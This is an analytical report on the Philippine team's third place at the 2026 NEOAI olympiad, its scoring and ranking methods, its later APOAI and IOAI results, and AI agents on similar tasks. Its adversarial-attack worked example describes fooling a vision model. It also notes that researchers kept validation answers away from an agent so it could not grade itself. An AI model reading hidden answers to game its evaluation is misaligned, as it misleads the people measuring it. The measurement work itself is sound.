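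Points under a formula like the IOAI's also depend on the baseline, so knowing the maximum would still not show how accurate Desuasido's models were. In the fill-in-the-blank task, a model with an accuracy of 0.97 would earn 96 points if the baseline scored 0.25 and the best contestant scored 1.0. If the organisers had provided a baseline that scored 0.90, the same model would earn only 70.

Under such a formula, an outstanding solution from one of the strongest contestants, who were mostly Russian and Romanian, would also have lowered everyone else's points for that task. The others would stay in the same order within the task, but it would add less to the gaps between their totals. Desuasido's rank is therefore easier to interpret than the score.

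### Supervision and AI assistants

The Russian students all competed at SberUniversity, where organisers could watch them. According to the IOAI, everyone else took part online by default, though *PH Secures 3rd Place Finish In Global AI Olympiad* also mentions local testing centres. Ateneo has not said whether the Filipino students used one or worked from home. BUILD had provided supervised exam conditions during training, so it could probably have done the same for the contest.

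There appears to be no public rule on whether online contestants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Some national selection contests openly allow them in early rounds, so a ban can't be assumed, even at an olympiad. NEOAI also had two purposes that might call for different rules. Russia used it to help choose its national team, which requires strict conditions, while the IOAI promoted it to other countries as practice.

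The answer matters because AI assistants can write the program for a standard solution in minutes, suggest which pretrained model to use and find errors in code. The IOAI takes their ability seriously enough to have created a separate competition for AI models. Under the IOAI (2026) rules, the models received the same tasks as the students at the start of each individual round in August and had six hours to submit solutions through Kaggle.

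If NEOAI allowed AI assistants, the scores partly reflect how well each student directed them, and students with access to better models may have had an advantage. If NEOAI banned them, the organisers would have needed a way to enforce the ban in bedrooms and classrooms in 17 countries. They could have recorded screens, required cameras or asked high scorers to explain their programs afterwards, but it is unknown whether they did any of this. There is no evidence that any contestant broke a rule. Still, the organisers could be more confident in the results of the 60 students who competed in person than in those of the 164 who competed online. This uncertainty applies to the Philippines and to all the online delegations it finished ahead of.

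## How the third place was worked out

The country ranking used "the average score of each nation's top three competitors", according to Ateneo's release on Asia Research News. The release includes only one of the three Filipino scores and none from other countries, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. They can still check much of the result using the several ranks and the size of the field given in the release.

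### The field of 224

Ateneo wrote that the Filipinos competed "against 224 young computer scientists". AI Alliance Russia counted 60 students on site and 164 candidates from 17 countries elsewhere, which also makes 224. Because the numbers match exactly, the two organisations were probably describing the same field, but this is an inference. The alliance never gave a total, and in May it said the 164 took part in "preliminary rounds". If some of them dropped out after a preliminary round, fewer than 224 students competed on 3 and 4 May.

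The total of 224 probably includes the twelve Filipinos, who entered from outside Russia and so should already be among the alliance's 164. Taken literally, "against 224" would mean 224 opponents and a field of 236, but official announcements use "against" loosely. For example, Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026) wrote that its team competed against 440 participants at the IOAI in August. The organisers awarded 220 medals, according to Asia Research News. At least half of IOAI contestants must win a medal, so the 440 must include the Singaporeans, because 220 medals would have been too few for a larger field.

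The release names contestants from Russia, Romania, Iran, Malaysia, Serbia, Cyprus and Mongolia. With the Philippines, that makes eight countries. Nine more took part if the alliance counted Russia among its 17 countries, or ten if it did not. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are likely candidates because they entered in 2025. No full list appears to be public, and the space for one on Central University's contest page has only the words "coming soon".

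In notes from an April meeting, the IOAI (2026) listed a "Northern Eurasia AI Competition (NEOAI)" among its subregional contests, with the same dates and web page as the olympiad. This suggests that the olympiad is the similarly named competition in the IOAI's current classification.

The sizes of the other delegations are also unpublished, but the alliance's figures give an average. If the 17 countries do not include Russia, 152 students came from the 16 countries other than the Philippines, or 9.5 per country, so the Philippine delegation of twelve was slightly larger than average. Some countries may have been far from that average, since Ateneo mentioned "independent competitors" as well as national delegations. A country with only one or two entrants has no top-three average, so the ranking may have included far fewer than 17 countries.

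### The twelve results

| Student | Overall rank | Equivalent tier |
|---|---|---|
| Juan Mateo J. Desuasido | 17th (365.79 points) | Gold |
| Daphne Eunice U. Acena | 51st | Silver |
| Theo Lorenzo T. Bustamante | 56th | Silver |
| Ryan James L. Alfaro | 57th to 100th | Bronze |
| Conrad Jeffrey C. Tan | 57th to 100th | Bronze |
| Troy Dylan T. Serapio | 57th to 100th | Bronze |
| Tristan Japheth L. Marquez | 57th to 100th | Bronze |
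| Aretha Cai Faustine M. Sy | 57th to 100th | Bronze |
| Ellison Matthew S. Ang | Unpublished (110th on Day 2) | Honourable mention |
| Almond Rose M. Obedoza | Unpublished | Certificate only |
| Jhareign S. Solidum | Unpublished | Certificate only |
| Noe Nathan Y. Arreza | Unpublished | Certificate only |

Ateneo gave exact overall ranks for only the first three students, but it also said that eight Filipinos finished in the top 100. The next five were in a lower tier than Bustamante, so they must have come between 57th and 100th.

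Ang's 110th place was for the second day alone. *PH Secures 3rd Place Finish In Global AI Olympiad* gives it as an overall rank. This is almost certainly a mistake, because 110th overall in a field of 224 would have put Ang in the bronze tier.

All 16 students who finished above Desuasido were from the Russian or Romanian delegation, so the best student from Iran, Malaysia, Serbia or any other country came 18th or lower. Thirty-three contestants finished between Desuasido and the next Filipino.

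### Why the tiers are "equivalent"

The IOAI's medal convention sets the cutoffs for gold, silver and bronze at one-twelfth, a quarter and half of the field. In a field of 224, one-twelfth is 18.67, so gold ends at 19th place, or at 18th if the organisers round down. Silver ends at 56th and bronze at 112th. All the known Filipino ranks fit these limits.

The IOAI itself rounds up medal numbers. Asia Research News reported that it awarded 37 gold, 73 silver and 110 bronze medals in August. Singapore put the number of contestants at 440. One-twelfth of that is 36.67, just under the number of golds, while a quarter is 110, the number of golds and silvers combined, and half is 220, the total number of medals. AI Alliance Russia gave a higher count of 465 contestants, perhaps because it included students in the separate programme for newcomers.

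Bustamante took the last silver place, 56th, which would have been bronze in a field of 220 or fewer. Ang's honourable mention provides another check, because it required fewer than half of the other students to do better than Ang on one of the days. On the second day, 109 of the other 223 did better, just under the halfway point of 111.5. In a field of 219 or fewer, Ang would not have received one.

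These two results are the best available evidence that the Russians at the camp and the students online shared one ranking. If Ateneo had worked out the tiers for only the 164 remote contestants, silver would have ended at 41st place. The results fit a field of 236, with limits at 20th, 59th and 118th, as well as they fit a field of 224.

The tiers are called "equivalent" because NEOAI does not appear to have given the Filipinos medals. Ateneo mentions only certificates. A place in the gold tier means finishing in the top twelfth of NEOAI entrants. A student in any tier would not necessarily win the same medal at the IOAI, where the field is different. Desuasido later won bronze there.

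### How the top-three average works

The calculation averages a country's three best scores. Because it uses points instead of ranks, how far ahead a student finishes affects the result. Every three points Desuasido gained raised the Philippine average by one.

One outstanding student can therefore make up for weaker teammates, but only to some extent. In this invented example, Country A has the best student and finishes second:

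| Country | Best score | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 366 | 250 | 240 | 285.3 |
| B | 300 | 290 | 280 | 290.0 |
| C | 330 | 245 | 230 | 268.3 |

Like Country A, the Philippines had one student far ahead of its next two. Three students from a country like B could have placed between 18th and 50th. If the ranking is correct, no country other than Russia and Romania had three students strong enough to outweigh Desuasido's lead.

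The Philippines would still have placed third, behind Russia and Romania, if the ranking had counted only each country's best student instead of the best three. Desuasido was the highest-placed contestant from outside those two countries. It is uncertain where the Philippines would have placed if the ranking had counted the best five or eight.

The other nine Filipinos had no effect on the ranking. The Philippines would still have been third if all five in the bronze tier had scored zero. Their results are evidence of the delegation's depth, which the ranking does not measure.

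### The advantage of a large delegation

A country with more entrants has more chances of a high score, and because only its top three scores are averaged, its low scores don't lower its average. To see how large this advantage is, suppose that all contestants are equally able and that their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution (a bell curve). The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the mean.

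A country with three entrants has to count all three scores, so its expected average is the mean. A country with four can drop its lowest score, which is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean. The four deviations have an expected sum of zero, so the other three should add up to 1.03 above the mean, on average, or an average of 0.34 each.

With twelve entrants, the three best scores are on average 1.63, 1.12 and 0.79 standard deviations above the mean, which average 1.18. The last column of the table converts the results into points for an invented contest with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100.

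| Entrants | Expected top-three average, in standard deviations above the mean | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 200 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 234 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 292 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 307 |
| 12 | 1.18 | 318 |
| 60 | 1.99 | 399 |

In this contest, a country with twelve students would finish, on average, 84 points ahead of an equally able country with four. It would also have a 75% chance of having the better top student, since it would have 12 of the 16 students. Russia, with 60 entrants, would finish 81 points ahead of the Philippines on average, even if their students were equally able.

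The benefit of each extra student shrinks as the delegation grows. Going from three entrants to four is worth 34 points, but going from ten to twelve is worth only 11. The Philippines therefore had a large advantage over countries with three or four students and a small one over an average-sized delegation. Romania's delegation may have been larger or smaller than the Philippines', so it is unclear which of the two benefited.

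These figures overstate the advantage if a country can tell in advance who its best students are, because it would enter them first and the tenth or twelfth student would seldom reach the top three. If it cannot tell, extra places are valuable because any student might do well. The Philippine results were hard to predict. Acena came second in the delegation but did not make the team of four for the IOAI. If IOAI PH had entered only those four at NEOAI, its top three would have been Desuasido, Bustamante and either Ang or Solidum, both of whom finished below the bronze tier. The Philippine average would have been lower, and the country might not have come third.

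### How twelve average contestants would have done

Twelve contestants picked at random from the field of 224 would divide the ranking into 13 stretches, each averaging 225/13, or about 17.3 places. On average, the best three of the twelve would therefore come about 17th, 35th and 52nd. The three best Filipinos came 17th, 51st and 56th.

The Philippines' top three thus did about as well as the top three of a random dozen students, or slightly worse. The delegation did better further down, with eight students in the top half compared with an average of six for a random dozen. But a random dozen would have at least eight there about one time in five.

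But the field was strong, since more than a quarter of the contestants were Russians who had already passed a national qualifying round. In the extreme case that all 60 finished in the top half, only 52 places there would have been left for the 164 remote contestants. Twelve remote contestants picked at random would have taken about four of them. The Philippines' eight would then be a very good result, which a random twelve would match only about 1% of the time. The truth is probably between the two cases, since some of the Russians likely finished in the lower half.

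Desuasido's result is also harder to explain by the size of the delegation. If Romania had about ten entrants, about 154 contestants came from neither Russia nor Romania, and twelve of them were Filipino. If all 154 were equally able, the chance that the best of them would be Filipino is about 8%.

The delegation was therefore probably stronger than a typical group of online contestants. It placed third because only Russia and Romania had a better top three, although its own top three were not exceptional in the field as a whole.

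### Other ways to rank countries

Ranking countries by the mean score of all their entrants would remove the advantage of size. Equally able delegations would have the same expected mean whether they had three students or 60. However, chance would affect small delegations much more. In the invented contest above, the mean of three scores would typically be off by 58 points, compared with 29 for 12 scores and 13 for 60. Countries with three entrants would therefore tend to fill both the top and the bottom of the table.

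A mean would also discourage countries from sending beginners, who would lower their country's average, even though the IOAI had promoted NEOAI as a chance to practise. At least three of the twelve Filipinos finished in the lower half of the field, and a mean would have counted their scores in full.

The median, or middle score, also avoids a systematic advantage for large delegations, and one extreme result affects it less. The Philippines would have done fairly well on it, because its sixth- and seventh-best contestants were both in the bronze tier. That puts the middle of the delegation between 57th and 100th place, ahead of the middle of the field. But the median would have given no extra credit for Desuasido's high score. Whether the Philippines would still have come third on the mean or the median depends on scores that are not public.

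Medal counts favour large delegations even more than a top-three average does. If all contestants were equally able, about half of each delegation would win medals, which would give Russia 30 and the Philippines six. Counts are fairer at the IOAI, where a country can have at most eight contestants, but even there they can mislead. A post on Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, ranks countries at the 2025 IOAI by their medals. Japan and Hong Kong tie for eighth with one gold, one silver and two bronze each, although Japan had only four contestants and Hong Kong had eight. The order also depends on how the medals are weighted. India, with six medals, ranks above Kazakhstan, with seven, because both won three golds and India won more silvers.

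The International Mathematical Olympiad adds up the scores of all six members of a team. In IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), one team has scores of 29, 24, 23, 21, 19 and 16, for a total of 132 and 31st place. The three lowest scorers contributed 56 of those points, or 42%, which a top-three average would have left out. Adding up every score is fair when most countries send full teams of six, but at NEOAI it would have rewarded countries simply for entering more students.

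Other contests with unequal delegations also count only the best students. The 2026 Asia Pacific Linguistics Olympiad had 70 contestants from China, 43 from Japan and 19 from Hong Kong. After marking the papers, the organisers treated the eight best from each delegation as its official participants (APLO, 2026). This makes the official delegations the same size, but larger delegations keep most of their advantage. If ability were distributed equally across delegations, the best eight of 70 would average about 1.65 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.89 for the best eight of 19.

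Counting the same fraction of each delegation would come closer to removing the advantage of larger delegations. If the ranking used the top quarter, the Philippines would still count three students, but Russia would count 15. If their students were equally able, the expected averages would be 1.18 standard deviations above the mean for the Philippines and about 1.25 for Russia, compared with 1.18 and 1.99 when each counts three. However, the place of a country with four entrants would depend on a single student's performance.

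Another option is for each country to name its three scoring members before the contest. A large delegation would then gain nothing if a student it hadn't named did unexpectedly well, and beginners could take part without lowering the country's score. A large country would still have more students to choose from, but it would have to predict which three would do best.

The top-three average is a reasonable compromise for an open contest. Countries can send beginners without lowering their ranking, and small delegations need only three students to be included. One exceptional contestant has less influence than in a ranking based on the best student alone. The method works best when delegations are of similar size, so the missing entry numbers matter for judging the third place. Size could explain a great deal of the result if the countries just below the Philippines sent three or four students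 each, but would explain little if they sent ten or twelve.

### Who calculated the ranking

Ateneo's release does not identify who averaged the scores. The organisers may have drawn up a national table and sent it to the delegations. IOAI PH may instead have calculated the ranking from a list of individual results, as the Codeforces post did for the 2025 IOAI.

The organisers do not appear to have published a national table. Central University describes participation in NEOAI as individual and shows no country ranking on its contest page. In its May announcement, AI Alliance Russia named the eight members of the Russian team and the winners of special awards, such as one for creativity, but did not say how any other country had done. In its account of the IOAI in August, the alliance did name the top three countries.

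Press coverage does not independently confirm the ranking. Newsbytes.PH's *PH ranks 3rd in international AI Olympiad* (2026) and the Daily Tribune (2026) repeat the release's account of it, often word for word. *PH Secures 3rd Place Finish In Global AI Olympiad* attributes its information to a statement from IOAI PH. All known reports of the third place therefore rely on information from the programme that selected and trained the team.

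This is common for olympiad results and is no reason to think the ranking is wrong. *Filipino students win 4 medals in Asia-Pacific AI Olympiad* also cites IOAI PH's Facebook page for the Philippines' national position at APOAI in June. The NEOAI release gives Desuasido's score to two decimal places, explains the averaging method and names the two countries that finished ahead, so any delegation with access to the standings could have noticed a mistake.

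Someone who chooses a ranking method after seeing the scores can pick one that favors their own country, but this is less of a concern here because counting only each country's best student also puts the Philippines third. A list of all 224 scores with each contestant's country would let anyone check the average and see how close the fourth country came.

### The certification rate

Ateneo also reported a "100% certification rate". This is the number of certificates divided by the number of Filipino entrants, or 12/12.

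The 100% rate probably measures completion. Ateneo did not mention a minimum score, and the three students without an equivalent medal or honourable mention also received certificates. If everyone who finished the contest got one, any delegation whose students all finished would also have a rate of 100%. The figure suggests that none of the twelve dropped out, which is a modest achievement in a contest that students could enter from home.

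There is no sign that NEOAI set a fixed standard for certification, as a professional qualification would. The certification rate also differs from the "100% medal rate" that Asia Research News reported for the four Filipinos at the IOAI, who had to finish in the upper half of the field to win medals.

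## How the same students did at the next two olympiads

Nine of the twelve students competed again by early August, at APOAI, the IOAI or both. These contests had closer supervision than NEOAI, so their results are a useful check on the NEOAI result from May.

### The Asia-Pacific olympiad in June

APOAI took place on 27 June, almost eight weeks after NEOAI. *Filipino students win 4 medals in Asia-Pacific AI Olympiad* reports that 129 students from 18 countries and territories took part. The Filipinos worked at BUILD from 2 p.m. to 8 p.m. without a break, with independent invigilators in the room. Asia Research News reported that the Chinese organising committee coordinated live Zoom monitoring of every site and that all contestants used the same cloud computers. Unequal hardware, which may have affected NEOAI, therefore could not have affected this contest.

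Noe Nathan Y. Arreza came 8th and won gold, and Troy Dylan T. Serapio won silver in 23rd place. Daphne Eunice U. Acena (42nd) and Jhareign S. Solidum (52nd) won bronze. The other four came 88th, 95th, 101st and 114th.

As a group, the eight Filipinos were almost exactly average for the field. Their average place was 65.4, and the middle of a field of 129 is 65. Eight contestants picked at random would on average have come about 14th, 29th, 43rd, 58th, 72nd, 87th, 101st and 116th. The four Filipino medallists did a little better than the first four of these places, and the next two did a little worse than the fifth and sixth.

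The Philippines nevertheless tied for sixth out of 18 with "several other nations" (The Manila Times, 2026). If four countries tied, they took sixth through ninth place, and ninth is near the middle of the table.

The tie also suggests that the organisers did not rank countries by average score, since averages with decimals are rarely equal. They probably counted medals. Saudi Arabia won one gold and three silvers, according to Riyadh Daily's *Saudi AI Team Wins Six Awards at Asia-Pacific Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*, so it would have tied with the Philippines on four medals. Counting only golds would not work, because five countries with at least two each, plus the Philippines and Saudi Arabia with one each, would need 12, and the IOAI's convention gives a field of 129 about 11. The sixth place in June and the third place in May therefore probably come from different methods, and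 the drop means little.

The Philippines also competed at APOAI without Juan Mateo J. Desuasido and Theo Lorenzo T. Bustamante, two of its three best students from May. Desuasido's school had announced in May that the student had earned a place on the team. Ateneo gave no reason for the change. The team might well have finished higher with both of them.

The 2026 APOAI was probably the first, as Ateneo said. AI Alliance Russia, which will help host the next edition, also wrote that China organised the first one in 2026, and the Saudi report calls the contest "inaugural". Some collections of practice problems list an Asia-Pacific olympiad from 2025, but this may be a forerunner that the organisers don't count, or the problems may have circulated under more than one contest's name.

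### The world olympiad in August

The IOAI followed in Astana, Kazakhstan, from 2 to 8 August. In March, the organisers had moved it from Abu Dhabi because of developments in the Middle East, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (2026).

Before travelling to IOAI, students spend a month working on three tasks at home, without earning points, according to its *Call For Tasks*. The first round of the individual contest continues those tasks, and the second has new ones. The 2026 edition followed this pattern, with six-hour rounds on 4 and 6 August. Students could therefore prepare for half of the tasks with a coach's help, whereas NEOAI is not known to have had a home round.

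In the first round, contestants worked with audio, controlled robots in a virtual environment and searched for words by meaning. In the second, they attacked a computer vision model, built a detector for text written by language models and generated versions of the olympiad's logo. Fifteen AI systems attempted the same six tasks in a separate contest.

The attack task shows how far the IOAI goes beyond ordinary model-building. In an adversarial attack, the contestant alters a picture so slightly that a person notices nothing, but the model gives a wrong answer. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. Suppose that these values run from 0 to 1, and that raising one of them by a full unit would change the model's score for the wrong answer by 0.01, up for some values and down for others. The contestant's program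 moves every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction raises that score. Each step adds only 0.00004, but together they add

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 = 5.9.

Under the softmax formula, an increase of 5.9 would raise the probability of the wrong answer from 1% to about 79%. The program finds the right directions with the same kind of calculation that training uses, but it adjusts the picture instead of the model. Real models are less regular than this example, so a contestant usually has to repeat the step several times.

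All four Filipinos won medals. Bustamante came 80th and won silver, placing ahead of one Russian and three Romanians who won bronze. Ellison Matthew S. Ang, Desuasido and Solidum also won bronze, so they finished between about 111th and 220th.

Reports differ on how many students they competed against. AlphaGalileo gives 466 from 108 countries and territories. Tuoi Tre News' *7 Vietnamese students win medals at International AI Olympiad* (2026) gives 471, and *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Turkish research agency TÜBİTAK, gives 473. Singapore's Ministry of Education gives 440 from 95 countries, as does *Cyprus IOAI Team Training* from JetBrains, the software company that trains the Cypriot team.

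Medals should be judged against the lower figure of 440 contestants, because half the field must receive one and the 220 awarded would be less than half of 466. Students from the newcomers' programme may account for some of the difference between the two figures, but only seven countries were in it in June. With 440 contestants, Bustamante finished in the top 18%, not the top 17% that Ateneo reported.

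Half of the field won medals, so four contestants picked at random would all win one about 6% of the time. All four members of the team won medals, which is therefore good evidence that the team was better than average for the IOAI. Such a result was not rare among the stronger countries, though. Russia, Poland, Romania and Kazakhstan each entered eight students, and all eight won medals. The silver was not unusual for a newcomer either. By Ateneo's count, 11 of the 18 countries making their debut won at least one.

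### Comparing the students

The table gives each student's place as a share of the field, so "top 8%" means 8% of contestants finished in that place or higher. A dash means the student did not compete.

| Student | NEOAI, May | APOAI, June | IOAI, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desuasido | Top 8% | – | Bronze (top 25% to 50%) |
| Acena | Top 23% | Top 33% | – |
| Bustamante | Top 25% | – | Silver (top 18%) |
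| Alfaro | Top 25% to 45% | Top 68% | – |
| Serapio | Top 25% to 45% | Top 18% | – |
| Sy | Top 25% to 45% | Top 88% | – |
| Ang | Lower half | Top 78% | Bronze (top 25% to 50%) |
| Solidum | Lower half | Top 40% | Bronze (top 25% to 50%) |
| Arreza | Lower half | Top 6% | – |

Arreza made the largest jump, from a certificate in May to a gold medal in June. Ang finished in the bottom quarter at APOAI and, less than six weeks later, in the upper half of a world championship.

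Seven students took part in both NEOAI and APOAI. A rank correlation measures how closely their order in one contest matches their order in the other. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Spearman's, the usual version, starts by ranking the seven from first to last in each contest. Ateneo published only tiers for most of the NEOAI places, so the first column is based on the assumption that Ateneo listed the students within each tier from best to worst.

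| Student | Order at NEOAI | Order at APOAI | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acena | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Alfaro | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Serapio | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sy | 4 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Ang | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| Solidum | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Arreza | 7 | 1 | 6 | 36 |

The squared differences add up to 64. For n students, the formula is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)),

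which here gives 1 − 384/336, or −0.14. On this measure, the order in May was no help in predicting the order in June.

That figure is very uncertain. Other orders consistent with the published tiers would give values from −0.39 to 0.32. Arreza accounts for 36 of the 64 points, and the correlation among the other six students would be 0.37. Even if the assumed order is right, a standard 95% confidence interval for seven students runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with either a strong link between the two contests or no link.

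### Why the order changed

Chance and the small number of tasks could explain most of the reshuffling. A student who misreads one task or picks the wrong model for it may lose a large part of the total. Suppose that results on any two tasks have a correlation of only 0.2, because each depends heavily on knowing the right technique. Adding up several tasks evens out some of this luck, but totals from a six-task contest and a three-task contest would still have a correlation of only about 0.5, even if nobody's ability changed. If the true correlation were 0.5, a group of seven students would show a correlation of −0.14 or lower about one time in ten.

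The seven were also similar in ability, since IOAI PH had chosen them all from the same small group of finalists. Ranking seven good students is harder than telling a strong student from a beginner.

Extreme results also tend to be followed by more average ones, because whoever comes first in a group has usually had some luck as well as skill, and the luck seldom repeats. This may partly explain why Desuasido, the best of the twelve in May, won bronze rather than gold in August. The stronger field at the IOAI is another likely reason.

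The subjects also differed. According to Ateneo, NEOAI tested machine learning, computer vision and audio processing, while APOAI tested machine learning, mathematical modelling and algorithmic problem-solving. A student with a background in mathematics or programming contests could have gained several places from that change alone. This is a plausible explanation for Arreza's result, but Arreza's scores on individual tasks are unknown.

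Training probably mattered too. IOAI PH had planned to continue training until June, so the students had up to eight more weeks of it before APOAI. A student new to the subject can learn more in that time than one who already knows the standard methods. Arreza and Solidum, who both rose from the lower half, fit this pattern. But Ang was also in the lower half in May and did not rise in June, so the evidence is weak.

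Finally, the conditions changed. NEOAI's online contestants may have had different computers and levels of supervision, while everyone at APOAI had the same. Desuasido and Bustamante, the leading students from May, both won medals in the supervised hall in Astana, and Bustamante placed higher there than at NEOAI. This suggests that their May results were sound and that conditions were not the main cause of the later changes. For the other students, the effect of conditions cannot be separated from the effect of new tasks.

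### Comparing the countries

Russia finished first at the IOAI, China second and Poland third, according to AI Alliance Russia. Polskie Radio confirms that Poland came third, with four golds and four silvers. Bursa's *Romanian students win gold at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Romania won three golds, two silvers and three bronzes. Kazakhstan, the host, came sixth with two golds, according to DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall*, so Romania placed fourth or fifth by medals. The two countries that beat the Philippines in May therefore both finished in the top five in August.

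Countries that sent a second team of four have an advantage in medal tables. JetBrains counted 118 teams from 95 countries, so 23 countries must have sent two. The Philippines sent only one team, so it could win at most four medals.

One way to allow for this is to compare only each country's best three students, as NEOAI does. Ranking by average score would require every student's points, which Ateneo and the press reports do not give, so the table uses medals as a rough substitute, counting 3 points for a gold, 2 for a silver and 1 for a bronze. The Iranian medal counts come from PressTV's *Iran wins four medals at 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Kyrgyz counts from the country's news agency, Кабар, in *Кыргызстандык окуучулар ЖИ боюнча эл аралык олимпиадада 2 медаль жеңди* (2026).

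| Country | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Average of best three | Entered NEOAI in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Poland | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.00 | Not named |
| Romania | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.67 | Not named, but entered in 2025 |
| Vietnam | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.67 | Not named |
| Singapore | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 | Not named |
| Iran | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.33 | Yes |
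| Türkiye | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.00 | Not named |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.67 | Not named, but entered in 2025 |
| Philippines | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.33 | Yes |

The Philippines comes last among these ten, though most of the others are among the strongest countries. But its four students averaged 1.25 points, above the average of 0.83 for the whole field of 440. Vietnam's eight students averaged 1.50, Kazakhstan's 1.75, Romania's 2.00 and Russia's 2.75.

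Ranked by golds and then silvers, the Philippines came 15th at best. The nine other countries in the table finished ahead of it, as did China and one unnamed country that finished above Kazakhstan. The countries in the table won 21 of the 37 golds. China finished behind Russia, so it won at most seven, and the unnamed country won at most four. That leaves at least five golds for countries below Kazakhstan, none of which can have won more than two. At least three of those countries therefore won gold, which puts at least 14 countries ahead of the Philippines.

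The Philippines' true position is probably in the twenties or thirties. Countries outside the table won 54 silvers, and any country with two of them would also rank above the Philippines.

Of the six leading countries whose names are known, only Russia and Romania certainly entered NEOAI. Ateneo's list of participants was incomplete, so some of the others may have sent students. But Ateneo named countries to show how strong the competition was, so it would have had good reason to mention China or Poland if they had entered. If China, Poland, Vietnam, Singapore and Türkiye had all entered and done as well as they did in August, the Philippines would have come about eighth.

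Iran is the clearest example of a country that lost to the Philippines in May but did better in August. Its best student at NEOAI came 18th or lower, yet its IOAI team won a gold and two silvers. Iran may have sent different students to the two contests, or only a few to NEOAI. The Philippines had twelve students at NEOAI who could produce three high scores, but only four at the IOAI.

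## How AI systems do on the same kind of problem

In August, fifteen AI systems attempted the six IOAI tasks in a separate contest, the AI Models Track. Its results would be the most direct evidence of how much AI systems can do by themselves in an AI olympiad, but as of early December 2026 the IOAI does not appear to have published them. The best substitute is a set of tests on old Kaggle contests, in which the strongest AI agents earn medal-level scores on about three-quarters of the tasks.

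### The AI Models Track

Each entry was a language model with software that let it write and run programs. It had the same two six-hour sessions as the students. IOAI's *AI Model Track* allowed an operator to start the system with a short prompt supplied by the IOAI and, if the system stopped, to enter a second standard prompt to make it continue. Operators could watch the output and restart a failed service, but could not correct an error or suggest an idea. The system had to submit its own solutions.

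The AI system could make up to 50 submissions per task. Kaggle ran the submitted code on standard machines with one graphics processor, and the IOAI set a target of under 30 minutes per run. Fifty half-hour runs would take 25 hours one after another, so to use all 50 submissions, a system would have to write faster programs or have several run at once.

The contest was still unequal despite the standard machines, because entrants could run the AI system itself on any hardware they could afford. A rich company's system could try many ideas on its own computers before using up a submission. The IOAI asked entrants to declare whether their systems had used the internet, search tools or several agents, and to publish the cost in dollars.

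The number of attempts an AI system gets can greatly affect its score. At the 2025 programming olympiad, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, with the same five hours and 50 submissions they had, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. GPT-5.4, a newer model, fully solved 40% of 300 olympiad-style problems when it had to write a single C++ program for each with no chance to test it, according to Mykhalko, Mitsa and colleagues (2026) in *Research on the Effectiveness of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Models*. The problems were different, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

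### A ranking without students

The IOAI ranked the AI systems only against one another, and its rules set the top of the scale for each task at the best AI score. So if the best AI system beat the best student, another system could earn fewer points than a student whose model was just as accurate.

The published figure will be a percentile, the share of entries that a system beat. The winner of a field of fifteen gets the same percentile whether it outscored every student in Astana or none of them. The rules reserve any comparison with people for the IOAI itself, "in bounded form", and the organisers will not release the underlying scores. These limits fit poorly with their stated aim of showing the public what current models can do.

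Entrants saw their percentiles privately and then had 48 hours to choose between their own name and a pseudonym. They could not withdraw, so a company that did badly could hide its identity, but its result would stay on the leaderboard. Only named entries can win medals. To qualify, an organisation must give the jury a confidential record of both sessions, with timestamps, all the model's input and output, and every program it ran, so that the jury can look for signs of human help. The rules also exclude models without public access from awards, because the jury could not reproduce their results.

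The timetable allowed three weeks for further submissions and up to three more for a technical report and approval by the jury and board. That would have put the awards in the second half of September, or somewhat later if entrants were slow to hand over their records. The IOAI also promised to release the tasks and datasets within six weeks of the contest, which would let outsiders run their own comparisons. It wrote before the contest that several major AI laboratories had expressed interest, but no list of the fifteen entrants appears to be public.

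### Agents on old Kaggle contests

The standard test for AI agents that build models is MLE-bench, which OpenAI assembled from 75 past Kaggle contests. *MLEvolve* (2026) describes the benchmark's design. Engineers picked the contests from 586 candidates and sorted them by how long an experienced engineer would need: under two hours for 22, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15. An agent receives the problem description and the data, works alone, and submits predictions for a hidden test set. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have won one on the original human leaderboard.

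The highest published medal rate comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*. Their agent starts by examining the data and the available hardware, and lists what is likely to hold a model back. For each of these problems it searches for possible remedies and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1. It then tests the remedies one at a time, starting with the highest value of

priority = confidence / (earlier attempts at the same problem + 1).

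A remedy with a confidence of 0.8 gets a priority of 0.2 if the agent has already tried to fix that problem three times. A remedy with a confidence of 0.5 for a problem the agent hasn't yet tried to fix gets a priority of 0.5, so the agent tries it first. If the change improves the score by as much as the agent predicted, the agent keeps it and raises the remedy's confidence. Otherwise, it undoes the change and lowers the confidence. A good contestant makes the same sort of decision when choosing which experiment to spend the next half hour on.

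Chen and colleagues also kept the validation answers outside the agent's workspace so that the agent could not read them or grade itself. The table shows their results and some earlier ones they collected.

| System | Language model | Hours per task | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Master (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 29.3% |
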